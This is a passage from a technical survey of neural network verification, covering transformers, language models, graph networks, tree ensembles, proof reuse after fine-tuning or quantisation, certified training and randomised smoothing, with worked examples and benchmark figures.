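Another entrant, ACT, reported all 200 as proved, but the benchmark has almost no known adversarial examples that could expose a false proof.

α,β-CROWN thus proved 62% of the transformer claims. On the TinyImageNet classifier, a convolutional ReLU network about 50 times as large, it proved 86% of the claims that no tool refuted. The data and training differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the type of operation can matter more than the number of parameters.

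Transformers are much easier to verify when they have few inputs. Another benchmark contains networks that generate a picture of a car at a requested distance and then estimate the distance from the picture. Each claim to verify is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. Some of the networks include vision transformers, and the largest network has 68 million parameters, but each has only five inputs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved 20 of the 21 problems, proving 8 claims and refuting 12. With five inputs, a verifier can split the input box, which tightens the bounds on every operation at once and requires no special rule for splitting softmax.

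### Language models

Researchers have also started to verify properties of language models, usually by letting the vectors that represent words vary slightly. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this with CORA's zonotopes, which give sound but incomplete results. The developers of NeuralSAT are working on ZonoGPT, a description of regions suited to large GPT models.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests two larger models, but not all of its results are strict proofs. The first model is BERT-tiny, a sentiment classifier with two layers and 4.4 million parameters, tested on inputs of eight tokens (words or parts of words). The second is GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. For GPT-2, the paper claims that the most likely next token stays the same. Computing detailed bounds for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary would take too much work,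 so the method computes them for only some tokens. For the rest, it uses a limit on how fast their scores can change.

That limit relies on a constant estimated from the model's observed behaviour and multiplied by a safety factor of two. The constant may still be too small, like the measured Lipschitz constants in the grid argument, so the GPT-2 results are not sound proofs. The experiments also ran α-CROWN, but only on a modified network that computes a different function from the original, with softmax rewritten and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) replaced.

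Another option is to design the model for the verifier from the start. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) builds a GPT-style model that a logical solver can encode. It replaces softmax with sparsemax, which is piecewise linear and also produces weights that add up to 1, and it uses a simpler normalisation and a variant of ReLU. Somani then extracts the part of the model that performs a particular task and verifies claims about it on a finite set of inputs. This makes exact answers possible, but they do not apply to existing models that use the standard operations.

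### Graph networks and video

A graph network works on a set of connected nodes, such as the junctions of a power grid. In each layer, a node combines its own values with those of its neighbours. If the connections are fixed, this combination is a weighted sum, so a basic graph network with ReLUs can in principle be verified by the same complete methods as any other ReLU network.

Tumlin and colleagues' method for graph networks computes the weighted sums exactly but relaxes the ReLUs, so it is sound but incomplete. They tested it on networks that predict voltages in a standard 24-node test grid, checking whether the voltage at each node stays within its limits when the power values at the nodes change by up to 0.01. They ran three types of graph network on ten examples each, and describe the experiment as a demonstration of feasibility, not a test of how far the method scales.

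If connections can appear or disappear, the verifier must consider many possible graphs. With 24 nodes there are 276 possible connections and therefore about 10⁸³ possible graphs. If at most two connections may change, there are only about 38,000, and the verifier can check each one separately or look for ways to cover many at once, as it can for changes to a few pixels.

NNV3 also handles video classifiers, whose convolutions extend over both time and the image. On a network that classifies four-frame clips of handwritten digits, it proved 7 of 10 claims and returned "unknown" for the other 3 at each of three perturbation sizes, from 1/255 to 3/255. The average time was about 36 seconds. More frames or larger images require more memory and time.

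### Decision-tree ensembles

Many classifiers for tabular data are collections of decision trees rather than neural networks. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as "is the first input at most 3?", that lead to a leaf with a fixed score. The classifier adds up the scores from all the trees.

Verifying one tree is easy because the verifier only has to find every leaf that the perturbation set can reach and take the worst score. With several trees, adding up each tree's worst score can give too loose a bound, because the trees may reach their worst scores at different inputs. Suppose one tree gives −1 for x ≤ 0 and 1 otherwise, and another gives 1 for x ≤ 0 and −1 otherwise. The total is always 0, but if the perturbation set includes inputs on both sides of 0, the separate worst scores add up to −2.

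An exact method must ensure that a single input can reach all the chosen leaves. In 2016, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph gave a mixed-integer encoding with a binary variable for each question. Extra constraints keep the answers consistent, so that an input value that is at most 3 is also at most 5. The output is constant between thresholds, so the encoding needs no relaxation of curved functions and is complete. The number of combinations of leaves can still grow exponentially with the number of trees.

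### The same function in a different form

Bounds depend on how a network computes its output as well as on what the output is, as the two versions of the recurrent update showed. ReluSplitter uses this to rewrite networks so that they are harder to verify but give the same outputs. Of the 120 problems in its competition benchmark, PyRAT solved 94, Bright 82 and NNV 57, although the time limit for the rewritten networks was three times as long.

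Rewriting a model in a different form can also make it easier to verify. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) rewrites a small transformer as a recurrent network, which allows bounds that are tighter and faster to compute when words in the input can change.

Two-level lattice networks show how much a special form can save. Such a network contains a list of linear functions and a list of groups of them. It takes the smallest value in each group and outputs the largest of these:

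$$f(x) = \max_{j}\ \min_{i \in G_j}\ \ell_i(x).$$

The output exceeds c only if every function in at least one group exceeds c. To prove that the output never exceeds c, the verifier can therefore solve one linear program per group, without splitting. Proving that the output never falls below c is harder, because different groups can supply the largest value at different inputs.

A lattice network with 64 linear functions of two inputs takes 192 numbers and the list of groups to describe completely. But many verifiers accept only ordinary layered networks, so the competition's lattice benchmark converts each lattice to that form. The resulting networks have up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT still solved all 32 problems, probably helped by having only two inputs to split. NNV solved 20, and nnenum, another star-set verifier, solved 14.

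Benchmark designers often change networks to suit the verifiers. One database system uses a network to choose which of several smaller networks should answer a query. Verifiers could not conveniently handle this selection step, so the designers trained a single larger network instead. In a benchmark on drone control, a small ReLU network replaces the equations of motion. The results apply to these replacements, so competition scores overstate how well the tools handle the original systems.

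### What general-purpose tools change

A tool with rules for more operations can enter more of the competition's benchmarks. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT covered all 24 benchmarks in the main track, NeuralSAT 22, NNV 19, CORA 13 and Bright 11. Bright supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs. Bright and PyRAT scored almost the same on Bright's 11 benchmarks, about 1,000 points each. PyRAT earned another 818 points on the other 13, which put it in third place and Bright in seventh.

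Tumlin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared 16 tools and tool versions. Fourteen accept basic feed-forward networks and 12 accept convolutional ones, but only three accept recurrent networks and three accept graph networks, in some cases only partially.

auto_LiRPA, the library that α,β-CROWN is built on, breaks a network into elementary operations and applies a linear bounding rule to each. It supports convolutions, recurrent networks, transformers and many nonlinear functions. A new architecture made only of supported operations therefore needs no new rules.

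Writing a verifier also takes much less work than it used to. The Stony Brook team built Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model from Anthropic, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) uses language models to write the bounding rules, which experts have mostly worked out by hand.

These advances make it easier to program known methods and extend them to new operations, but each rule must still be shown to be sound. A competition can expose a false proof only if some tool finds an adversarial example, so a record without errors is good evidence of soundness but not a guarantee.

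A sound rule may still be too loose to prove anything. Vibecheck accepted both the traffic-sign networks and the vision transformers, but it proved none of the claims about the traffic-sign networks and just over half of those about the transformers. For curved functions and products, a general tool still leaves gaps that splitting never closes completely. Some operations do not fit the usual framework at all. Agate, another 2026 entrant, could not handle operations whose output size depends on the input.

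NNV3 has a mode that uses no bounding rules. It runs the network on thousands of sampled inputs and estimates a region that should contain nearly all outputs. The method works for any architecture, but it is not exhaustive because the region may leave out some outputs.

Memory is a further limit. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* explains that standard implementations of bound propagation keep the network's weights and the coefficients of the bounds on a single GPU. A tool may therefore support every operation in a network and still be unable to verify it because the calculation does not fit in the GPU's memory.

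## Whether a proof carries over to a changed model

A robustness proof holds only for the weights the verifier used. Fine-tuning continues training on new data, pruning sets small weights to zero, and quantising rounds weights to fewer digits. All three can void the proof even if the architecture stays the same.

### Changing one number

In the two-neuron example, x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and the margin is 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its smallest value is 0.5. If fine-tuning lowered the constant from 2.5 to 1.9, the smallest margin would be −0.1, and the input (1, 1) would be an adversarial example.

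Changing a single weight can also make the claim false. Suppose neuron 1 receives wx₁ + x₂, where w was originally 1. For w ≥ 1, the smallest margin is 1.5 − w, so the claim is still true at w = 1.2, where the smallest margin is 0.3, but false at w = 1.6, where the smallest margin is −0.1.

The old proof can't be used to tell these two updates apart. When both neurons are on, it uses the formula 2.5 − 2x₁, which is wrong for both new networks. At w = 1.2 the correct formula is 2.5 − 2.2x₁, so the claim still holds, but a new calculation is needed to show this.

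### Starting from the old splits

The cases in an old branch-and-bound proof can be reused when the weights change, but their bounds need recomputing. The cases still cover the whole perturbation set because every input satisfies either z₁ ≤ 0 or z₁ ≥ 0, whatever the weights are.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that saves the tree of splits from the original network's proof. On the updated network, IVAN starts from the final cases of that tree, computes each bound with the new weights, and splits further wherever a bound does not prove the property. It is therefore as sound and complete as the branch and bound it builds on.

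The two-neuron proof had three final cases. At w = 1.2, their new bounds are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, so three calculations prove the claim. Starting from scratch takes five, because the verifier first bounds the whole square and then the half with z₁ ≥ 0, and neither bound proves the claim. A tree with n final cases has n − 1 failed cases above them, so if the new network needs the same tree, reusing the final cases avoids computing just under half of the bounds.

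IVAN also shrinks the tree to save more computation. For each split, it measures how much the lower bound rose in the half that improved less. If the rise was below a threshold, IVAN deletes the split, keeps the later splits under that half, and discards those under the other half.

Pruning is a heuristic and can remove a useful split. In the two-neuron proof, splitting on neuron 1 left the bound for one half at −0.5, no better than before, so IVAN would delete that split and start with neuron 2. At w = 1.2, splitting on neuron 2 proves the half with z₂ ≤ 0 but gives a bound of −0.7 for the other half, which IVAN then has to split on neuron 1. IVAN therefore computes four bounds, one more than with the unpruned tree. The proof takes longer but is still sound, because IVAN bounds every final case on the new network.

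Ugare and colleagues compared IVAN with verification from scratch on five image classifiers. They rounded the weights to 16 or 8 bits and, in a separate stress test, changed every weight at random by 2%, 5% or 10%. The table gives the speedups. A figure below 1 means IVAN was slower.

| Network | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 512 neurons | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
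| MNIST, convolutional, 9,508 neurons | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 4,852 neurons | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wide, 6,244 neurons | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deep, 6,756 neurons | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

The old tree becomes a poor guide as the weights change more. According to Ugare and colleagues, even the 2% test changes a network more than quantisation, pruning or fine-tuning usually does. However, they did not test a fine-tuned network, so the evidence for that case is indirect.

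Most of the gain came from a few hard claims. On the fully connected network with 16-bit weights, one claim took 75.5 seconds from scratch and 1.7 seconds with IVAN, which reduced a tree of 345 cases to 14 that needed bounding. The 83 claims with little or no speedup took IVAN 16 seconds in total. On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, where the verifier splits inputs instead of neurons, IVAN was 9.5 times faster for 16-bit weights and 3.1 times faster for 8-bit weights.

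For the image classifiers, the comparison used a verifier that solves a linear program for each case on a CPU. A current GPU verifier computes bounds for thousands of cases at once, so removing a few hundred may save much less time.

### Conclusions that cannot be reused

A verifier can safely reuse a split after the weights change because a split only divides the inputs, but a clause it learned from the old weights may not hold for the new ones. The branch-and-bound verifier in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) keeps records similar to these clauses, and carrying them over to changed weights would be unsound.

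In the two-neuron example, the original proof shows that any adversarial example must satisfy the clause "neuron 1 is off or neuron 2 is off". At w = 1.6, the input (1, 0) turns both neurons on and has a margin of −0.1. A verifier that kept the old clause would skip this adversarial example, and if it also kept the other old clauses, it would accept a false claim as proven. Reusing stored limits on a neuron can cause the same error, so the verifier has to recompute them unless nothing before that neuron has changed.

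### Proof templates

A template is a region of values at a hidden layer for which the verifier has proved that the remaining layers always give a positive margin. To check a new claim, the verifier bounds the network only up to that layer. If the resulting region lies inside the template, the claim is true and the verifier can skip the rest of the network. Otherwise, the verifier continues as usual and has lost only the time spent on the comparison.

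Suppose the template for the original two-neuron network contains all pairs of neuron outputs between 0 and 1.2. The margin is then at least 2.5 − 2.4 = 0.1 everywhere in the template. Inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 produce neuron outputs of at most 1, which fall inside the template, so the template proves a claim about those inputs. Inputs from the whole square produce outputs of up to 2, so the claim about the whole square needs the ordinary proof.

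What an update does to a template depends on where the changed weights are:

- Raising w to 1.2 changes a layer before the template, which stays valid. The verifier must bound the inputs again, and the first neuron's output now reaches 1.1, still inside.
- Lowering the constant from 2.5 to 2.3 changes the part after the template. The same inputs still fall inside, but the template now guarantees only a margin of −0.1, so it proves nothing.

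*Proof Transfer for Neural Network Verification* (2021) introduced templates for sharing work between proofs of different claims about one network, such as claims about the hundreds of positions a patch can take on the same image. Das and colleagues credit the version Fischer and colleagues published in 2022 with reducing computation by a factor of up to 2.9, though it was of limited use for convolutional layers.

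*Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) extended templates to quantised and pruned copies of a network. Its tool, FANC, makes each template by letting the pixels in one area of the image vary by as much as the verifier can prove safe, and enclosing the resulting hidden values in a box. FANC then runs the unaltered image through each copy up to the template's layer and widens the box to include a small region around the result. The transfer is sound because FANC then tries to prove the widened box safe on the copy's remaining layers, and discards any template that fails.

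FANC's four test networks had 1,400 to 8,960 neurons and were all trained to resist patches. On copies with rounded weights, verification with templates was 1.0 to 4.1 times as fast as without them, with a median of 1.55. The smallest speedup was on a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with 8-bit weights, at most 14%. On copies with 10% to 90% of weights removed, the median speedup was 1.48. The times for rounded weights exclude the time needed to create the templates, which FANC creates once on the original network and reuses for every copy.

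The results for rounded networks do not apply to hardware that computes with whole numbers, because the weights were converted back to floating-point numbers before computing. For changes to three pixels anywhere in the image, FANC checked 1,000 random choices of pixels per image, which is enough to measure speed but not to prove robustness to all such changes.

Templates are also useful only when there are many related claims to verify about the same image. If every pixel may change by up to ε, there is only one region to check per image, and making a template takes more computation than it saves.

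### When a template saves time

Das and colleagues give a formula for the speedup. Suppose a network has L layers, with m templates at layer k, and the verifier has r claims to check. Let g be the cost of making one template, measured in full verification runs, c the time to compare a claim with one template as a fraction of a full run, and ρ the share of claims that fall inside a template. If every layer takes equally long, the speedup is

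$$S = \frac{1}{\,1 + \dfrac{g\,m}{r} + c\,m - \rho\,\dfrac{L-k}{L}\,}.$$

The second and third terms in the denominator are the computation needed to make and compare templates, and the last is the computation that matches avoid. Suppose a seven-layer network has one template and 75,000 claims, making the template takes as much computation as ten full runs, and each comparison takes 5% as much as a full run.

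| Template at layer | Share of claims that match | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 2.46 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0% | 0.95 |
| 6 | 100% | 1.10 |

At layer 2, the template saves work overall once about 7% of claims match it. At layer 6, 35% must match, because a match there skips only one layer. With 100 claims instead of 75,000, the work of making the template would raise the threshold at layer 2 to 21%.

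Match rates depend largely on which neurons are unstable. If a claim's region falls inside a template, every neuron that is unstable for the claim is also unstable for the template. Suppose 20 claims each have ten unstable neurons in a layer of 200. If all the claims have the same ten, a template with only those ten unstable can cover them all. If no two claims share an unstable neuron, a template that covers them all must have all 200 unstable, and its bounds will probably be too loose to prove anything.

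Das and colleagues therefore measured jointly stable neurons, the share of a layer's neurons that are stable in at least a given percentage of claims. They studied twelve networks with the same design, seven layers of 200 neurons, trained in six ways on each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each network, they used 100 images and tested changes to random sets of up to 30 pixels and to 2 × 2 patches. On the MNIST networks, they also tested small rotations combined with shifts in contrast and brightness.

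Layers with more jointly stable neurons nearly always had higher match rates. Both tended to rise with depth, and match rates were generally higher for networks trained to be provably robust. But joint stability was not sufficient for a match. On CIFAR-10, networks with standard or PGD training had many jointly stable neurons in early layers but few matches, because the neurons' ranges still differed too much between claims.

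These differences make a fixed choice of layers risky. Das and colleagues' tool, FastCert, tries one, two or four templates at each promising layer, estimates the match rate from 200 sampled claims per image, and keeps only the layers where the formula predicts a gain. If no layer qualifies, it verifies without templates.

They tested FastCert on another set of twelve networks, with 1,400 to 8,448 neurons, using 750,000 claims per network from two covering-design verifiers for few-pixel changes. With two ways of computing bounds, this gave 48 comparisons. The earlier method always puts one template at each of layers 2 and 3. Three of the comparisons show the range of results, with speedups measured against using no templates:

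| Network | Earlier method: matches, speedup | FastCert: matches, speedup |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large, trained against patches | 87.0%, 1.91 | 98.6%, 2.10 |
| MNIST, PGD training | 0.5%, 0.91 | 88.7%, 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 0.0%, 0.90 | 0.0%, 0.99 |

FastCert was faster than the earlier method in 46 of the 48 comparisons, by an average factor of 1.13. Averaged across the individual results, FastCert's speedup over using no templates was about 1.24, compared with about 1.09 for the earlier method. Where templates could not help, the earlier method slowed verification by 10.1% on average and FastCert by 1.6%.

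These gains are modest and come from favourable conditions, with tens of thousands of claims about each image and no change to the weights. Updating the network adds the computation needed to prove every template again.

### Proofs that cover a range of weights

A proof can also allow for changed weights in advance. Ugare and colleagues derived a limit for updates that affect only the last layer's weights. Let B be the smallest lower bound among the final cases of the old proof, and H the greatest length that the vector of last-hidden-layer outputs can have, as far as the verifier can tell. If the last layer computes the margin directly, the old splits still prove the claim for any change to its weights of length less than

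$$\delta = \frac{B}{H},$$

where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. (If the layer computes class scores instead, the limit is smaller by a factor of √2, because the margin is the difference between two scores.)

In the two-neuron example, B is 0.5 and H is 2, so the limit B/H is 0.25. This limit is exact here, because changing the first output weight from −1 to −1.25 makes the margin zero at (1, 1). An engineer who has stored B and H can check a small last-layer update with one division, without running the verifier.

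Changes to earlier layers pass through later ReLUs, so they need to be handled differently. NNV3, for example, can replace each weight in a layer with an interval. A proof using these intervals covers every network whose weights fall within them, but it is harder to obtain.

The margin must be positive for every network in the range. If w can be anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2, the smallest margin in the two-neuron example drops from 0.5 to 0.3. The term wx₁ also becomes a product of two unknowns, so fixing each ReLU as on or off no longer makes the network linear, and ordinary ReLU splitting is no longer complete.

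Finally, small uncertainties in the weights add up. Rounding to 8 bits typically moves a weight by up to 0.4% of the largest weight in its layer. If that largest weight is 0.5, the input to a neuron connected to 784 white pixels could be off by as much as 1.5. Real rounding errors mostly cancel, but the intervals have to allow for the case where they don't. When the new weights are already known, verifying them directly avoids all three problems. Verifying a range of weights is more useful when one proof has to cover many versions of the model, or when the hardware cannot hold the weights exactly.

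### Verifying an updated model

The following order puts the checks that need the least computation first:

1. Run the new network on the original inputs and on every adversarial example found for the old one. Any wrong answer on a member of the perturbation set refutes that claim immediately. Then run a fresh attack, because an update can create new adversarial examples.
2. Check what changed. If only the last layer's weights did, and by less than the stored limit, the old proof still holds. If the update added or removed neurons, splits on neurons may no longer make sense, but splits of the input box and coverings of pixel sets still do.
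3. For all other updates, recompute every bound with the new weights. Old splits can serve as the starting cases, and old templates as candidates that need a new proof. Discard learned clauses and any neuron limits that depend on changed weights. An enumeration has to run again in full.
4. Time a sample of claims with and without reuse. If the old tree or templates slow the verifier down, as they did after large random changes, start from scratch.
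5. Save a checksum of the new weights file, the final list of cases and the bound for each. For templates, save the new proof of each one and the match for each claim. A reviewer can then confirm that the cases cover the whole perturbation set and recompute any bound. The record should also name the software and hardware, because the same weights can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

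## What to do when the proof does not finish

A timeout neither proves nor disproves the claim, and the same verifier with the same settings will usually time out again. An engineer can narrow the claim, give the verifier more time or better settings, retrain the network to make it easier to verify, or accept a weaker guarantee.

### A smaller perturbation set

A proof for one radius covers every smaller radius, because the smaller set of inputs lies inside the larger one. A verifier can therefore look for the largest radius it can prove by trying the midpoint between a radius that worked and one that failed, then repeating.

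In the two-neuron example, suppose x₁ and x₂ may each move by up to r. Without splitting, the linear bound on the margin is 2.5 − 3r, which is positive for r below 0.83. The true smallest margin is 2.5 − 2r, so the network is robust for any r below 1.25. Between 0.83 and 1.25, the network is robust but proving it requires splits. On real networks, proofs in that range can take a long time, as Reluplex's steeply rising run times on the aircraft networks showed.

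A proof for a smaller set of input changes gives no information about changes outside that set. If a camera's noise can change pixel values by 2/255, a proof at 1/255 doesn't cover all of that noise. A report should give both the radius the application needs and the radius the verifier proved.

When a verifier that splits the input box times out, its proofs for the smaller boxes it finished still hold. A controller with five inputs can check at run time whether its current input lies in one of those boxes, and switch to a simpler backup if not. This is less practical when the verifier splits on neurons, because the resulting regions are harder to describe, and for images, which have too many inputs to split.

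### Stopping hopeless runs early

If each further level of splitting doubles the number of cases, ten times as much time allows only about three more levels. It therefore makes sense to give extra time only to claims whose proofs are likely to finish.

In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) trained a program to predict which runs will not finish within the verifier's 600-second limit. It makes a new prediction every 10 seconds, based on the state of the search. Some inputs are fixed at the start, such as the number of unstable neurons, the first lower bound and how close an attack came to succeeding. Others change during the run, such as the share of cases already proved, the current bound and the depth of the splits. The predictor is a random forest, which combines the votes of 200 decision trees. When its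 confidence in a timeout exceeds 99%, the program stops the run and records "unknown".

Across three verifiers, the predictor identified 84% of timeouts on average and wrongly stopped 5% of the solvable claims that were still running after 10 seconds. Average running time fell by 64%. For α,β-CROWN alone, total running time over 11 benchmarks fell from 326 to 71 GPU-hours, and the number of settled claims from 5,785 to 5,768. The best result was on a vision transformer, where running time fell from 41.9 to 1.9 GPU-hours without leaving any additional claims unsettled. The worst was on a small MNIST network with nearly all claims solvable, where early stopping saved 16 minutes but left 10 more claims unsettled.

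Stopping a run by mistake cannot make a false claim look proved, so certified accuracy remains a valid lower bound. But the predictor needs training on full-length runs of the same verifier on the same benchmark. The experiment used four fifths of its runs for this and did not count their time when calculating the savings. With 500 claims, that leaves little time to save. With 10,000 claims about one network, training on a few hundred full runs could save more time than it takes.

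### Better settings

Verifiers have many settings, such as how to choose the next neuron to split and how long to spend tightening bounds, and the best values differ between networks. König, van Rijn and Hoos used automatic configuration, in which a program tries many combinations of settings on sample problems and keeps those that work best. They built a portfolio of settings for the mixed-integer solvers inside two verifiers, which reduced CPU time by average factors of up to 4.7 for MIPVerify and up to 10.3 for Venus.

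A faster verifier doesn't necessarily finish many more claims. König reports that, on one benchmark, configuration reduced timeouts by average factors of only 1.14 and 2.81. Exponential growth in search time would explain this, since a hard claim may need a thousand times more work than the time limit allows.

GPU verifiers are also difficult to configure. Ladner and colleagues cite the complexity of configuring leading verifiers as one reason for entering the deliberately basic SuperSimple in the 2026 competition. In the same year, Kaulen and Hoos published a method for configuring α,β-CROWN automatically. NeuralSAT's developers instead entered their tool without tuning it to the benchmarks.

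Tuning the verifier's settings does not weaken the guarantee, as long as they affect only the search. It should be the first thing to try, ideally on a sample of claims separate from those in the final report.

### Training a network to be provable

Certified training changes the network instead of the verifier. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the correct class does badly. Let dⱼ be the correct class's score minus the score of class j. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is

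$$L(d) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-d_j}\Big).$$

Robust training should lower the worst value of this loss over the whole perturbation set. Finding that value exactly is as hard as verification, so there are two substitutes. The adversarial loss, L_adv, uses the score differences at an input found by PGD, and can be too low because PGD may miss the worst input. The certified loss, L_IBP, uses a guaranteed lower bound on each dⱼ, computed layer by layer with interval bound propagation (IBP). It is never below the true worst loss, but is often far above it.

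In the method that Gowal and colleagues introduced, training minimises

$$\kappa\,L_{\text{clean}} + (1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{IBP}},$$

where L_clean is the loss on the unaltered input. Training starts with κ = 1 and a radius of zero, then gradually lowers κ and raises the radius. Without this gradual start, training is unstable.

Two later methods soften the certified loss:

- SABR computes interval bounds over a small box, τ times as wide as the full one. It places this box around an input found by PGD and keeps it inside the perturbation set. With τ = 1 the loss is L_IBP, and as τ approaches 0 it becomes the adversarial loss. If d̲ⱼ is the interval lower bound on dⱼ over the small box, the loss is

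$$L_{\text{SABR}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-\underline{d}_j}\Big).$$

- MTL-IBP keeps the full box but mixes the two losses, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

$$L_{\text{MTL}} = \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{adv}}.$$

Here are the values for the two-neuron example on its original square, treated as a two-class problem.

| Loss | Margin used | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.5, at (0, 0) | 0.08 |
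| Adversarial | 0.5, at (1, 1) | 0.47 |
| SABR, τ = 0.4 | −0.3, bound over the small box | 0.85 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.5 | 0.5 and −1.5, one in each loss | 1.09 |
| IBP | −1.5, bound over the whole square | 1.70 |

SABR computes its loss on only a small box inside the perturbation set, so a low loss does not prove robustness over the whole set. MTL-IBP's loss is not a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss either. With both methods, a verifier still has to check the full perturbation set after training.

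### Why this leaves fewer unstable neurons

Take a neuron in the first layer that computes c on the original input. When every input value may change by ε, the neuron's interval extends from c by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

in each direction. The neuron is unstable if this distance is greater than |c|. The clean loss depends only on c, so ordinary training has no reason to avoid wide intervals. The certified loss depends on the ends of the interval. Training can lower it by shrinking weights that add more to the width than to the correct answer, or by moving a harmful neuron's whole interval below zero. A neuron that is off throughout the set passes no uncertainty to the next layer.

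Suppose training subtracted 2 from the input of each neuron in the example. Both inputs would then lie between −4 and 0, so both neurons would be off everywhere in the square. The margin would be 2.5 for every allowed input, and interval bounds would prove the claim without splitting. But the network would also treat every input in the square alike, so if those neurons had been helping to tell two classes apart, they would no longer do so there.

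The example exaggerates a conflict that also occurs in real networks. Interval bounds become looser with depth, so training on L_IBP alone suppresses more of the network than robustness requires. SABR and MTL-IBP suppress less and leave some neurons unstable for branch and bound to split later. This improves accuracy but makes the final proofs harder, so verification can still time out on networks trained for it.

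### The price in accuracy

Current figures are available for the six networks used in the competition's certified-training benchmark, which Konstantin Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues report the networks' accuracy. The last column below adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, giving the highest value it could reach if every unfinished claim were true.

| Data and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Upper limit |
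|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 32.36% |

Ordinary training gets well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images right, so certified training at 8/255 costs more than 30 points of standard accuracy.

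At 8/255, more verification time or a better verifier could raise the standard-width network's verified accuracy by at most 1.3 points. The network misclassifies 42.8% of images, and another 20.4% have known adversarial examples, so a larger gain would require a different network.

The two CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 are harder to compare. The wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower, but so many of its proofs timed out that it could be the more robust of the two. The standard-width network is still the better choice for someone who needs proofs today.

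Retraining also requires the training data and the freedom to replace the model. The resulting proofs apply to the new network, so they don't settle the claims that timed out on the old one.

### The 2026 re-evaluation of certified training

Published comparisons of these methods have been less reliable than their precise figures make them look. Each method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy through settings such as τ and α, but papers usually reported only one setting per method, so a method could look better simply because its developers had chosen a different balance or spent longer tuning it.

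In a re-evaluation for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Kaulen and colleagues compared whole Pareto fronts instead. A network is on a method's Pareto front if no other network found for that method is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one. They automatically searched 300 combinations of settings for each method and benchmark. To limit computation, they used fast incomplete verifiers during the search and ran α,β-CROWN only on the best networks.

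Nearly all the earlier results could be improved. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR gained more than one point in both standard and certified accuracy over its best published result. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP gained about two points in both. CROWN-IBP, an older method that combines interval and linear bounds, gained almost six points of standard accuracy at 2/255. The search showed that its gradual move from clean to certified loss mattered, although later researchers had dropped this step as unnecessary.

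At the small radii, SABR generally gave better standard accuracy and MTL-IBP better certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods, including plain IBP, contributed to the combined front and the differences were modest, so much of the apparent progress at that radius had come from tuning. The networks were all similar in design and the input changes were all ℓ∞ boxes, so the ranking may not hold for transformers or for changes to a few pixels.

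Published accuracies are also probably higher than the networks would achieve on new images. Researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their re-evaluation so that their results would be comparable. When they tuned on separate images from the CIFAR-10 training set instead, every front was worse, though setting aside a fifth of the training images may account for some of the drop.

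On CIFAR-10, raising the time limit from 100 to 1,000 seconds did not change the final fronts. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, it increased the verification time from 208 to 1,311 hours for MTL-IBP and from 227 to 1,585 hours for SABR. Kaulen and colleagues argue that the field should train networks that take less computation to verify instead of relying on ever longer limits. That seems right for anyone who has to repeat the proofs after each update.

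### Randomised smoothing

Every option so far needs the model's weights. Randomised smoothing is the main method that can guarantee robustness over large perturbation sets using only the model's predictions. Its standard form comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, 2019).

The method builds a new classifier from the original one. Given an input x, it adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, runs the original model on many such noisy copies and returns the most common answer. Suppose the model returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Then the smoothed classifier returns A for every input within a Euclidean distance of

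$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

from x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the curve below it. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

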